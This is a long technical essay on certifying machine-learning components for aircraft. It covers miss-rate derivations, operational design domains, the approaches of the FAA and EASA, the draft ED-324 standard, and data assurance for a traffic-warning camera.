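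The failure condition is only minor because the pilot is also looking for signs. A fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a failure condition, allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component fails to confirm. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so the allowance per taxi operation is half that, 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Pai also corrects the original fault tree by classing a missing alert as a malfunction. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated it as equivalent to loss of the alerting function, but an alert can be missing while every part of the system is available and apparently healthy. The distinction matters for learned components generally, because a network that overlooks something gives no sign that anything is wrong.

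Next comes the number of images. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second, and the system has to detect signs from 85 metres away. On these figures the aircraft covers about 46 metres before the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking, which leaves roughly 1.2 seconds for detection. In that time the network examines twelve images. The component confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so it fails if the network misses it in seven or more. If each image has the same probability p of a miss, and misses are independent, the failure probability is

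P(at least 7 misses) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and the formula then gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in a tenth of images would thus be good enough for a component that must not miss more than 1 sign in 5,000.

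Dmitriev and colleagues required only five detections out of twelve and, using a Poisson approximation, allowed a miss probability of 0.19 per image. With these values, the exact formula gives a combined miss probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the overall allowance. Small changes in the rule for combining images can greatly affect the target for the network.

The last step is to decide how much test data is needed. Pai wants the miss rate measured in testing to be within 0.012 of the true rate, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger difference. The 0.012 is half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124. An inequality that holds for any distribution of inputs then gives a requirement of 26,393 independent samples. Pai calls this number pessimistic, and methods that make stronger assumptions could require fewer samples.

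The greatest difficulty is the assumption that the images are independent, since whatever hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the others. In the extreme case where all twelve succeed or fail together, the component misses 1 sign in 10, even though the network still meets its requirement of 0.1 per image. That is 500 times the component's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, but replies that independence is used only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them, including the limit for the whole component, on realistic sequences.

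That reply is fair, but it limits what the derivation achieves. The figure of 0.1 is a useful goal for the people training the network, and a network that falls well short of it is unlikely to be adequate. Meeting it proves little about the component, so the much stricter figure per taxi operation still needs its own evidence. The developer of the traffic-warning camera should therefore keep the target per encounter, not per image. Pai also leaves false detections for later work and says the current requirements are too optimistic because they omit these errors.

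### Specifying the operational design domain

A miss rate is only meaningful alongside the conditions in which it applies. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers for two descriptions of these conditions. The operational domain covers the whole system, while the operational design domain covers only the machine-learning component, in finer detail. Car makers use "operational design domain" for the whole system, which can confuse engineers who borrow their methods. The component's domain has to trace back to the system's where the two overlap. Developers use the component's domain to decide what data to collect and whether the data are complete.

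The finer description is necessary because a network receives only images or sensor readings. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) includes a step that converts the system's conditions into attributes of the component, according to what the system perceives. For the traffic-warning camera, with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, part of the result might look like this:

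| Condition in flight | Permitted range | What it changes for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 5 km or more | Contrast between the aircraft and its background |
| Sun | At least 10° above the horizon | Brightness and glare |
| Other aircraft's wingspan | 8 to 20 m | Width of about 20 to 50 pixels head-on at 1.5 km |
| Closing speed | Up to 200 knots | How quickly the aircraft grows in the image |
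| Background | Sky, cloud, fields or woods | Texture behind the aircraft |

Setting a range for each parameter is not enough, because some combinations of conditions are much harder than any one condition alone. The camera may work with a low sun in clear air and with 5-kilometre visibility at noon, but detect almost nothing when it faces a low sun through haze. The developer could add a rule that the sun must be at least 30° above the horizon whenever visibility is below 10 kilometres. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of a domain, and the relations between them its ontology. The relations are much harder to write down in advance than the ranges, especially when they involve weather.

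The definition of the domain also has to include how often each condition occurs. Under the earlier assumptions, a camera that just meets the target of 1 in 500 misses about 1.8% of encounters in haze and 0.02% in clear air. If an owner moves to an area where haze accounts for one encounter in five instead of one in ten, the failure condition becomes nearly twice as frequent. It then exceeds its limit, even though every encounter is still within the permitted ranges and neither the network nor the pilot has changed.

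### Deriving a domain from recorded data

Experts usually write the domain early in development, when they may not know which combinations will occur. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), propose constructing it afterwards from recorded operating conditions. Each record is a point whose coordinates are parameters such as altitude and speed. The method surrounds each point xᵢ with a kernel, a smooth function aᵢ(x) that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines the kernels into a score between 0 and 1 for any condition x:

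a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x))

A condition belongs to the domain if its score is above a threshold. Kernels are wider where records lie close together and narrower around isolated ones, so a single odd record adds little to the domain. If engineers know that certain conditions are outside the domain, the method shrinks nearby kernels until the scores for those conditions are low enough. Finally, engineers use held-back records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions, such as 10%.

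The DLR researchers tested the kernel method on a collision-avoidance system whose true domain they knew, using 622,110 recorded states for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the true domain. But it accepted only 46% to 66% of the test points inside the domain, because the records did not cover large parts of it. Enclosing all the records in the smallest convex shape is simpler but much less cautious. When the researchers declared one region of the vertical data forbidden, the convex shape accepted 55% of the test points there, compared with 4% for the kernel method and about 0.5% once that method had examples from the region.

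Such a domain describes where data exist, not where the system is safe. Christensen and colleagues point out that it includes dangerous conditions that occur in the records and excludes valid ones that do not. The method also works only with measured parameters. If nobody recorded the sun's position on test flights, no calculation on those records can add it to the domain. The method is probably best used to check the experts' version. Conditions that the experts permit but the records lack need more data, while conditions in the records that the experts never considered need a decision on whether to permit them.

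### A narrow domain or a wide one

Narrowing the domain makes the evidence easier to gather, but it can remove most of the benefit. Without the traffic-warning camera, the pilot misses one encounter per 1,000 hours. With haze in the domain and the target met, camera and pilot together miss one per 100,000 hours. If the developer excludes haze, the camera has to meet the target only in clear air, where the pilot misses just 5% of encounters. If camera and pilot miss independently there, the camera may miss about 1 in 45 and still keep the failure condition at 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is far easier to show than 1 in 500. But the pilot then has no help in haze, where most of the missed sightings occur, and still misses one encounter per 1,800 hours overall. The system would meet its target with more than half of the original danger remaining. Someone also has to notice when the haze begins, or the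 pilot may trust the system outside its limits.

A better choice here is to keep haze in the domain and give it a separate target. If the camera misses no more than 1 encounter in 100 in haze, and no more than 1 in 100 in clear air, the failure condition stays within 10⁻⁵ per hour even though the pilot is much worse in haze. The overall target had to be 1 in 500 only because the camera's misses were concentrated where the pilot was weakest. The developer does need enough encounters in haze to show that the haze target is met. Two categories may not be enough, because the camera and the pilot may both miss an encounter more often in thick haze than in thin haze.

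Experiments on the runway-alignment network show a similar trade-off. Paul and colleagues report results for five versions of this small network, trained on images from a flight simulator in which a Cessna 208B moved along one runway. Each figure below is the sum of the squared errors in position and heading, so lower is better.

| Training images | Tested in the morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
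|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon only | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast only | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Training on all four conditions made the network somewhat worse by day than the specialised versions, most noticeably under overcast skies. At night it did better than the version trained only on night images, so widening the domain need not worsen performance everywhere. But its night error was still four to six times its daytime error. The average error over all the test images, about 6.4, describes neither day nor night performance. A developer with these results could restrict the system to daytime, or keep night in the domain with its own target and collect more night images.

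### How an omitted condition comes to light

The table also shows how easily a developer can overlook a condition. Someone who had collected only daytime images would have seen the afternoon network score between 3.3 and 3.9 on all of them, and more daytime testing would not have revealed that its error at night was about twenty times as large. The developer has to look for data from outside the conditions already covered, and then report the results for each condition separately.

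Night is an obvious condition to try. Less obvious ones usually show up as failures that the listed parameters cannot explain. Suppose the traffic-warning camera misses 20 encounters in flight trials, and 14 of them come from one week. Visibility, sun, background and the other aircraft were much the same as in other weeks, when the camera performed well. If two groups of encounters look alike on every listed parameter but have very different miss rates, the list is probably incomplete. The engineers go back to the images and find dead insects on the part of the windscreen that the camera looks through.

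They can then add windscreen condition to the domain and collect images through dirty glass, or exclude dirty glass and require the pilot to clean it before each flight. Either way they have to revisit the target, because insects on the windscreen may also obstruct the pilot's view. Pai argues that failures on disturbed or abnormal inputs generally come from an inadequately defined domain, just as engineers treat a lack of robustness in conventional software as a fault in its requirements. On that view, retraining the network on the 14 missed encounters would be the wrong first response. It might fix those cases, but it wouldn't establish how often windscreens are dirty or whether the existing test data represent dirty windscreens.

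Finding the pattern depends on recording enough about each encounter, including details that don't yet seem relevant. If the developer had stored only the outcome and the five listed parameters, the 14 misses would have looked random.

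## Agreeing with the authority on what will count as evidence

The developer of the traffic-warning camera now has a function, a target and a domain, but still has to agree with the authority on what would show that the camera meets the target. This question rarely comes up for ordinary software, because authorities accept DO-178C as a means of compliance (a method for showing that a product meets a rule). Neither the FAA nor EASA has yet recognised a general method for machine learning, so each developer has to work one out with the authority.

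It is best for the developer to agree with the authority on what will count as evidence before collecting it. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses no more than 1 encounter in 100, the developer needs 299 encounters without a miss in haze and another 299 in clear air. The authority may ask how thick the haze was, who decided whether a warning came in time, and how many more encounters the developer would have flown after a miss. If the developer settles these points only after the trials, the authority can't tell whether the developer made the choices to suit the results, and it may want the trials flown again.

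### One project at a time

The FAA does not expect to need new regulations for learned systems. Its existing regulations require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and does not create an unacceptable hazard, without specifying how it must work internally. They were general enough to cover software when it first appeared in aircraft. However, the FAA considers its guidance on how to comply, which covers software and complex electronics, inadequate for trained models.

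In its roadmap of July 2024, the FAA explains why it has not simply written new guidance. "Given the lack of experience and uniformity in AI safety assurance", it argues, a single guideline requiring one type of evidence for all applications might not be feasible, usable or appropriate. It wants companies and its own staff to learn from individual projects first, starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. The path from one project to general guidance has up to five stages:

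1. The applicant tells the FAA early on that the design uses machine learning. The FAA intends to take part directly in such projects because they are novel.
2. The FAA and the applicant write an issue paper, which records the open question, their positions and eventually the method they agree on.
3. If existing regulations do not adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA issues special conditions, which are extra requirements for that design.
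4. After several issue papers on similar uses, the FAA writes a position paper setting out what they have in common.
5. Once policy is stable, the FAA publishes an advisory circular for everyone, in harmony with other authorities.

Issue papers normally stay between the FAA and the applicant, so other developers learn little from a project until the FAA reaches one of the later stages.

One project has already produced an approved issue paper. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, sought approval for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function uses a small neural network to replace an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm. It needs only Level D because the pilot decides whether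 to follow the advice.

Collins began with a white paper covering the network's design, intended use and operational design domain, the origin and selection of the training data, the training procedure and its settings, and test results against the requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the regulations. Their agreement covers several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands on the network, although the network is only a small part of a larger system.

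This account comes partly from the applicant, since Cofer works for Collins. It also leaves out how many test cases the FAA wanted and what error rate it accepted. Another developer can use it to learn which subjects to cover, but not how much evidence is enough.

The altitude function is also an easy case because the network stands in for an existing algorithm, so engineers can run both on as many inputs as they like and compare the answers. The traffic-warning camera has no such reference, so somebody has to establish where the other aircraft really was. The FAA recognises this difference and proposes in its roadmap to study three kinds of use separately: networks that replace a slow or intractable calculation, networks that recognise features of an image, and networks that perceive the surroundings. Success with the first kind provides little evidence about the other two.

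The roadmap also includes a timetable for turning such projects into general policy:

| Planned output | Purpose | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Tell applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a route to certification early | Draft in late 2024 |
| Policy memo | List considerations from which the FAA and an applicant can start an issue paper | Draft in late 2024 |
| Position papers | Record stable policy for particular uses, based on several issue papers | Early 2026 |
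| Advisory circulars | Give general guidance | None set |

None of these appears to have come out by early October 2026. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September, but it doesn't cover final documents, so the empty list isn't conclusive. The industry has been waiting for this policy, though, and if the FAA has issued any of it, the release has attracted very little notice.

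The FAA is slow to turn issue papers into general policy on other subjects as well as AI. A draft bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have the FAA create stable policy, where practicable, on subjects that commonly come up in issue papers and special conditions. Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*, report that the bill had bipartisan support and that Congress was still considering it in August.

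### The draft industry standard

An industry standard could spare developers much of this negotiation. DO-178C became the accepted method for software after an international committee wrote it and the authorities recognised it. SAE International and EUROCAE hope to do the same for machine learning with the guidance they are drafting together, ARP6983/ED-324.

The first issue covers equipment for crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and ground systems that manage air traffic. It applies only to offline supervised learning, in which engineers train a model before service on examples with known answers. The committee has left reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, to a second issue. Information security and human factors are also out of scope for now. The standard would therefore not help the developer of the traffic-warning camera show whether pilots look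 outside less once they have the system.

The standard sets objectives for each stage of development. Developers write requirements for the component and lay out its architecture. They define the data quality they need, collect and prepare the data, and split it into training, validation and test sets. They then design and train the model, and check both that the requirements were right and that the model meets them. The severity of a failure determines which objectives apply and what records developers have to keep.

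The committee draws these stages as a W made of two Vs. The first V ends with a verified model on the developer's computers. In the second, engineers build that model into aircraft software or hardware and test it again. Between the two, they have to show that the model still performs as it did after training. A developer might, for instance, train with 32-bit numbers and then round them to 8 bits for a small aircraft computer, which could turn some borderline detections into misses. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers can check this only by comparing the models once the component is in its wider software or system, not by testing individual pieces of software or hardware.

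In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also define safety in machine learning by performance at agreed thresholds, so a model can be correct and still make some errors. For example, a camera that misses 1 encounter in 100 could be correct if the agreed threshold allows it. The threshold and the test conditions therefore matter far more than they would for a conventional program.

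### The ceiling at Level C

The developer has to carry out the usual functional hazard assessment before using the standard. If the component needs a level above C, the standard does not apply. SAE International and EUROCAE justify this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B.

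The Level C ceiling limits the harm that a mistake in a new method can do, and helps people discover the mistake sooner. It doesn't make a mistake less likely, because the method would be just as new at Level C as at Level A, so novelty alone doesn't quite justify the ceiling. With a large fleet, people can check the limit for a major failure condition within weeks, but checking the limit for a hazardous one takes years. Level C is therefore roughly the highest level at which experience in service could expose a faulty method soon after it came into use. The committee does not give this reason, but it seems the best argument for putting the ceiling where it is.

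The traffic-warning camera is just within the ceiling, while the system that steers an aircraft along the runway is well outside it.

The committee had aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists it as a draft and gives a new target of 31 December 2026. The earlier schedule included a period for outside comments, which EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced for August and September 2025, and then a second SAE International ballot in March 2026. The group plans to publish the supporting information, the worked use cases and a report on reinforcement learning in mid-2027. Even if the standard comes out on time, its first users will have to apply it for about six months without the use cases.

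### EASA's concept papers and proposed rule

EASA started with general guidance and intended to approve products afterwards. In its early reasoning, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), the main challenge is to guarantee that a model trained on a sample of data will perform adequately on data it has not seen, so assurance should concentrate on the data and the learning process. EASA calls this learning assurance, meaning planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component performs as specified, generalises to new inputs and copes with disturbed ones.

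EASA sets out what this involves in a series of concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's classification of AI applications. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight. Issue 2 does not cover Level 3, which is for systems that operate with little or no human involvement. These levels describe how work is divided between people and machines, whereas a development assurance level depends on how severe a failure would be. The traffic-warning camera is at Level 1 because it only informs the pilot, but it still needs development assurance Level C.

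The objectives in the concept paper resemble those in the draft standard. Developers must define the data quality they need and check that their data meets it. They must test the model on independent data, quantify how much worse it could perform on new inputs than on the development data, and show that moving it to the aircraft's computer has not degraded it. EASA also wants explanations suited to different people. An engineer investigating a fault needs to understand how the model reached its output, while a pilot needs just enough information to use a warning properly. The system must also record data so that investigators can reconstruct the events of an accident.

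A concept paper is guidance, not law. EASA also works project by project, using special conditions and certification review items, which are similar to the FAA's issue papers. It starts each agreement from the concept paper's objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. They also report that EASA will initially accept only offline supervised learning, and nothing at Level A or B. As with the altitude function in the United States, a developer can't claim a lower level just because the model is one part of a larger system.

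In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules or facts) and Level 3 applications, in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent. Its scope is much wider than that of the draft industry standard, but EASA calls the document an exploration, so the inclusion of a technique does not mean EASA is ready to approve it.

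Binding requirements are coming through a separate process, rulemaking task RMT.0742. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA (2026) still described the notice as a proposal in a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. No final decision appears to have followed, so European applicants continue to depend on agreements for individual projects.

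The industry standard was supposed to support this rulemaking, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main worry about the standard was its timing. The worry was justified, because the proposed rule came out more than a year before the standard's current target date.

For an applicant, the European and American routes are more alike than they first appear. EASA advises other authorities to ask about the intended function, its limits, the human's role, the data and the plans for monitoring before they discuss how to approve a system. The Collins white paper covers much the same subjects. EASA also recommends early technical talks that commit neither side. Its text has influence beyond its own applicants. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) refers to Issue 2 in its regulatory notice on AI.

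### Judging the process or the trained model

The authorities disagree more about what deserves attention. The FAA thinks that the draft standard concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they end up with. It has told the industry that applicants should write requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and then show that the deployed system meets them. For the traffic-warning camera, each might lead to a question like these:

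| Characteristic | Question for the traffic-warning camera |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its outputs match the known answers in the development data? |
| Behaviour | What does it report inside its domain, and what does it report outside, for example in thick fog? |
| Expected error | How often will it miss an aircraft on new flights? |
| Level of confidence | How sure is the developer of that figure? |
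| Sensitivity | Does a slightly darker image make it lose an aircraft it had found? |
| Data completeness | Do the images cover all permitted conditions? |

The argument for judging a system by its behaviour is that the people on board depend on what it does, not on how it was built. *Certifying the Future*, from Autonomy Global, reports a panel discussion in which one speaker, Ford, wanted to verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on system safety. "The pilot doesn't care whether it's a neural network or conventional software", Ford said. A developer could meet every objective for data and training and still produce a poor model. Nobody has a record showing that models built to these objectives turn out safe, so an authority that insisted on them might impose a lot of work for an unknown benefit. Training techniques also change quickly, and objectives written for current techniques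 may not suit later ones.

Supporters of detailed objectives can reply that a test reveals only the faults its data can expose. If the developer of the camera collected every image between ten in the morning and three in the afternoon, and set some aside for testing, the test results could be excellent even though the camera was useless in low sun. Someone reviewing the data collection would probably notice. Records of the data and training also help engineers find the cause of a failure in service and judge whether a retrained version needs new evidence. A list of objectives also lets applicants plan and cost the work, instead of discovering late in a project what the authority wants.

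The two positions overlap. EASA's objectives include extensive tests of the trained model, and the FAA's list includes the completeness of the data. An expected error also means little unless the test data represent real flights. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how much the authority should care about the examples and settings used to train the model if the developer has good independent test data.

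The evidence an authority should accept probably depends on the target. For a limit of 1 miss in 100 encounters, the developer can measure the miss rate directly, and a good result on representative encounters would be convincing even if the training had been haphazard. For a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, no feasible test is long enough, so the authority would have to rely heavily on a development process that has no track record yet. Neither testing nor process evidence therefore offers much support at Levels A and B, which is consistent with both authorities' reluctance to start there.

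A developer who wants to sell in both markets may have to satisfy both authorities. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicate certification could cost enough to keep machine learning out of aircraft. They want the authorities to run joint pilot projects and to accept each other's findings under the safety agreement between the United States and the European Union. Until then, they advise companies to develop components in a way that can meet the stricter requirement on each point. From the first day, the camera's developer would be wise to keep the detailed data records that EASA expects. The developer can run more performance tests later if the FAA asks for them, but can't reconstruct where a batch of images came from if nobody recorded it at the time.

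### Whether existing software standards are enough at Level D

Some engineers argue that low-criticality components need no new standard. The main obstacle to using DO-178C on a trained network is the missing link between high-level and lower-level requirements. At Level D, developers must test the software against its high-level requirements, with normal and abnormal inputs. They need not verify lower-level requirements or measure how much of the code the tests exercise, so the standard's hardest demands for a network don't apply. In these engineers' view, a developer can meet every Level D objective by organising the work suitably, for instance by freezing the model before programmers implement it and keeping the data under the same version control as the code.

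This shows that a network can comply with the standard, but compliance may give less confidence than it does for ordinary software. When a conventional program passes a test at one altitude, engineers can usually read the code and see that it will treat nearby altitudes the same way, but they can't do this with a network. The network's requirement may also be statistical, such as a limit on the proportion of aircraft it misses, and DO-178C does not explain how many test images are needed to show that the network meets such a limit, or how to choose them. A developer could therefore satisfy the wording of the objective with a small, unrepresentative set.

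The consequences are limited at Level D, because the failure conditions are minor and a large fleet would soon reveal a component that was much worse than expected. Existing standards, with some added evidence on test data, look like a reasonable basis at this level. The FAA seems to agree, since its first guidance is supposed to rely on existing standards and add whatever low-criticality neural networks need. The Collins project was also at Level D, and its white paper still covered the training data and the operational design domain.

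The argument does not extend to Level C, where developers must also verify lower-level requirements and show that tests have executed every statement in the code. A network has no meaningful lower-level requirements, so the developer would fail the first objective. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can cover all of a network's code, so the developer would learn nothing by meeting the second.

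### Overarching Properties

Another way to avoid a poor fit between objectives and networks is to return to the purpose of the objectives. The FAA, NASA and industry have developed the Overarching Properties, three that any system should have, whatever its technology. Intent means that the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete for what people need. Correctness means that the system does what the description calls for in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond that description is harmless.

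The applicant writes an argument for each property, with more rigour where the risk is higher. For the traffic-warning camera, the applicant would have to explain in the argument for intent why 15 seconds is enough warning and why the limit is 150 metres. Test encounters throughout the domain would support the argument for correctness. Innocuity is harder to show for a network than for a conventional program, where engineers can look for code that no requirement calls for and remove it. A network's weights all take part in almost every output, so the developer can't isolate an unneeded part and has to search for unwanted behaviour instead. For example, the network might have learned to associate aircraft with contrails and warn of traffic when there is an old contrail in the sky but no aircraft nearby.

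The Overarching Properties partly address Rushby's complaint that the purpose of most older objectives is not written down. A developer who cannot trace a network's weights to requirements can propose different evidence, and the authority can ask which property it supports. In its roadmap, the FAA considers the approach promising where traditional methods do not readily fit, and describes work with industry on case studies. It also planned to finish a survey of unexpected behaviour in learned systems by the end of 2025, which would give developers a list of behaviours to check for when they argue for innocuity.

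This freedom makes more work for the authority. An inspector can check fairly quickly whether a developer has met a listed objective, but has to judge an original argument on its merits, and two inspectors may disagree about whether it is good enough. This is a serious drawback for a technology with which the FAA admits it lacks experience. At present, the properties are probably most useful for organising an issue paper, where the FAA's specialists are already involved and can discuss each argument with the applicant. The applicant and the FAA would still have to agree on how many encounters the camera must handle correctly, because the properties do not determine that number.

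### Road vehicles and industrial systems

Arguments of this kind are already normal for automated road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its use. The standard does not prescribe one development process or a minimum number of test miles. A company with little operating history can rely on analysis, simulation and road tests if it explains why they are sufficient. It must also choose measurements that would reveal a mistaken assumption once vehicles are in service, and act on the results. Bezzecchi and colleagues list UL 4600 among the documents that the aviation committee considered.

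ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, also calls for an assurance argument but gives more detail about the work needed to support it. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, specify and check their datasets, test the trained model, and continue to monitor it after release. This detail makes it closer to EASA's objectives than UL 4600 is. Where a component has no service record, the evidence comes from the data and tests before release, and later monitoring is meant to find problems they did not reveal.

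The industrial standard IEC 61508 is more restrictive about service history. A developer who wants credit for earlier use needs documented operation of the same element in similar conditions, which a new model cannot have. The related technical report on AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which offers guidance but sets no requirements, sorts technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class. They are not sufficient for the second, but developers can identify additional methods to fill the gaps. No known set of methods is adequate for the third. A deep network for detecting aircraft would fall into the second class at best, and the developer would have to justify the additional methods.

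These documents give an aviation applicant useful ideas about evidence, but they do not replace the authority's agreement. An American car maker certifies its own vehicles against federal standards and can apply UL 4600 voluntarily, and no authority has to accept the safety case before sale. But the developer of the traffic-warning camera has to persuade the FAA before the first customer flies with it.

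## Evidence from training and test data

Before the first customer flies, most of the developer's evidence comes from recorded images. The developer trains the network on some of these and holds others back for testing. The value of a test result depends on where the images came from, who decided what was in them, and how closely they resemble images from future flights.

### The W-shaped process and its records

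EASA's method for producing this evidence is the W-shaped process, which it developed with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based flight software. EASA published the first joint report in 2020. A second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, extended the work to the computers that run a neural network in flight. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on that project, using the example of a camera system that detects other aircraft, much like the traffic-warning camera. Daedalean sells such a system, so it had an interest in finding a workable route to approval.

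The shape is older than its use for machine learning. According to *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025), software engineers had already added a second V to the usual V of design and testing, so that testing could start alongside development instead of after it. For the traffic-warning camera, the steps and their records would look roughly like this:

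| Step | Work on the camera | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | State how sharp the images must be, how accurate the labels must be and which conditions both must cover | Data quality requirements, linked to the operational design domain |
| Collection | Record flights, or obtain recordings from others | The source, date, place and camera for every image |
| Labelling | Mark every aircraft in every image | Labels, instructions to the labellers and results of checks |
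| Splitting | Divide the flights into training, validation and test sets | Three fixed lists, and a check that they share no data |
| Training | Fit versions of the network on the training set and compare them on the validation set | Settings, training curves, validation results and one frozen model |
| Verification of the trained model | Run the frozen model on the test set, and on noisy and unusual images | Test results, an analysis of the failures and an estimate of error on new data |
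| Implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer | A description of each conversion and its expected effect |
| Re-verification on the target hardware | Run the test set again on that computer | A second set of results, with every difference explained |
| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the team used the data correctly throughout | A review covering all the earlier records |

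EASA asks developers to plan all of this at the start and, while preparing for training, to set the acceptable error and the expected performance on each data set. It also asks that every operation on the data be reproducible. If the finished camera often misses white gliders, engineers can use these records to find out how many white gliders were in the training flights and whether the labellers marked them. Otherwise, they could only collect more images without knowing whether that would fix the problem.

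Mistakes in data collection are easy to overlook. EASA's examples include using one camera in development and another in service, taking all the data from a single source, and cleaning the data badly. An engineer who deletes blurred images as defective may remove the only images that show what the camera records when the engine vibrates.

EASA accepts altered copies of real images, such as rotated or cropped ones, and synthetic images to fill gaps in the data. It prefers a test set of real data, with synthetic data added where necessary. But when a network replaces an existing calculation, like Collins's altitude function, the original calculation can supply the whole test set.

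If the model fails its verification, the developer may improve the data or the training and try again. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, in which case the developer needs a new one. A sensible budget for the camera therefore includes flights for at least two test sets.

Re-verification is a sensitive check on the conversion. If the trained model detected an aircraft in an image and the converted model does not, the conversion or the new computer must be responsible. Engineers agree beforehand how large a difference they will tolerate. Because re-verification uses the same images as before, it provides little new information about how the camera will perform in flight. Graphics processors need further attention, since existing guidance for aircraft hardware does not fully cover how their internal operations interfere with one another.

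*Formulating an Engineering Framework* accepts the general process but reports a criticism that engineers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment, and others not at all. The objectives on data coverage are an example, because nobody can list everything that might appear behind an aircraft.

### Completeness and representativeness

A data set is complete if it covers all the conditions in the operational design domain. It is representative if it is an independent sample in which conditions occur as often as they will in service. EASA asks for both properties in the training, validation and test sets.

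One way to check completeness is to divide the range of each domain parameter into bands and count the data in every combination. For the traffic-warning camera, three bands for visibility, four for the sun's height, three for wingspan, four for closing speed and four types of background give 576 combinations. A combination with no data needs either more flights or a reason why it cannot occur.

The result depends heavily on the width of the bands. Doubling the number of bands for each parameter would give 18,432 combinations, and a data set that looked complete before would have many gaps. The developer therefore has to justify the bands, ideally by showing that the network performs about equally well throughout each one.

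Counting also can't show that a parameter is missing from the list. Cima and colleagues' domain includes the bank angle of the aircraft carrying the camera, up to 60 degrees either way. The five conditions for the traffic-warning camera omit this angle, although a steep turn tilts the horizon and can put fields in the part of the image that usually shows sky. Comparing the list with one for a similar system is an easy way to find such omissions.

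Standard statistical tests can check representativeness for a single parameter. Suppose flight records show sky behind other aircraft in 50% of encounters, cloud in 20%, fields in 20% and woods in 10%. A test set of 300 encounters should contain about 150, 60, 60 and 30 of these, but the developer's set has 180, 60, 45 and 15. The chi-squared test adds up (actual − expected)² / expected over the four backgrounds, which gives 17.25. A representative set would exceed 7.8 only 1 time in 20, so this one contains too much sky and too little woodland. For a continuous quantity such as the sun's height, engineers can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

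A data set can pass these tests on each parameter separately and still lack an important combination, such as haze with a low sun. EASA also thinks such tests may be too shallow for images. One alternative, from the first Daedalean study, is a function that estimates the probability that a set of images belongs to the intended domain. Developers can check, without needing labels, that this probability is high for images from the domain and low for images from outside it. However, a function that correctly rejects images of desert and snow may still accept an unfamiliar kind of haze.

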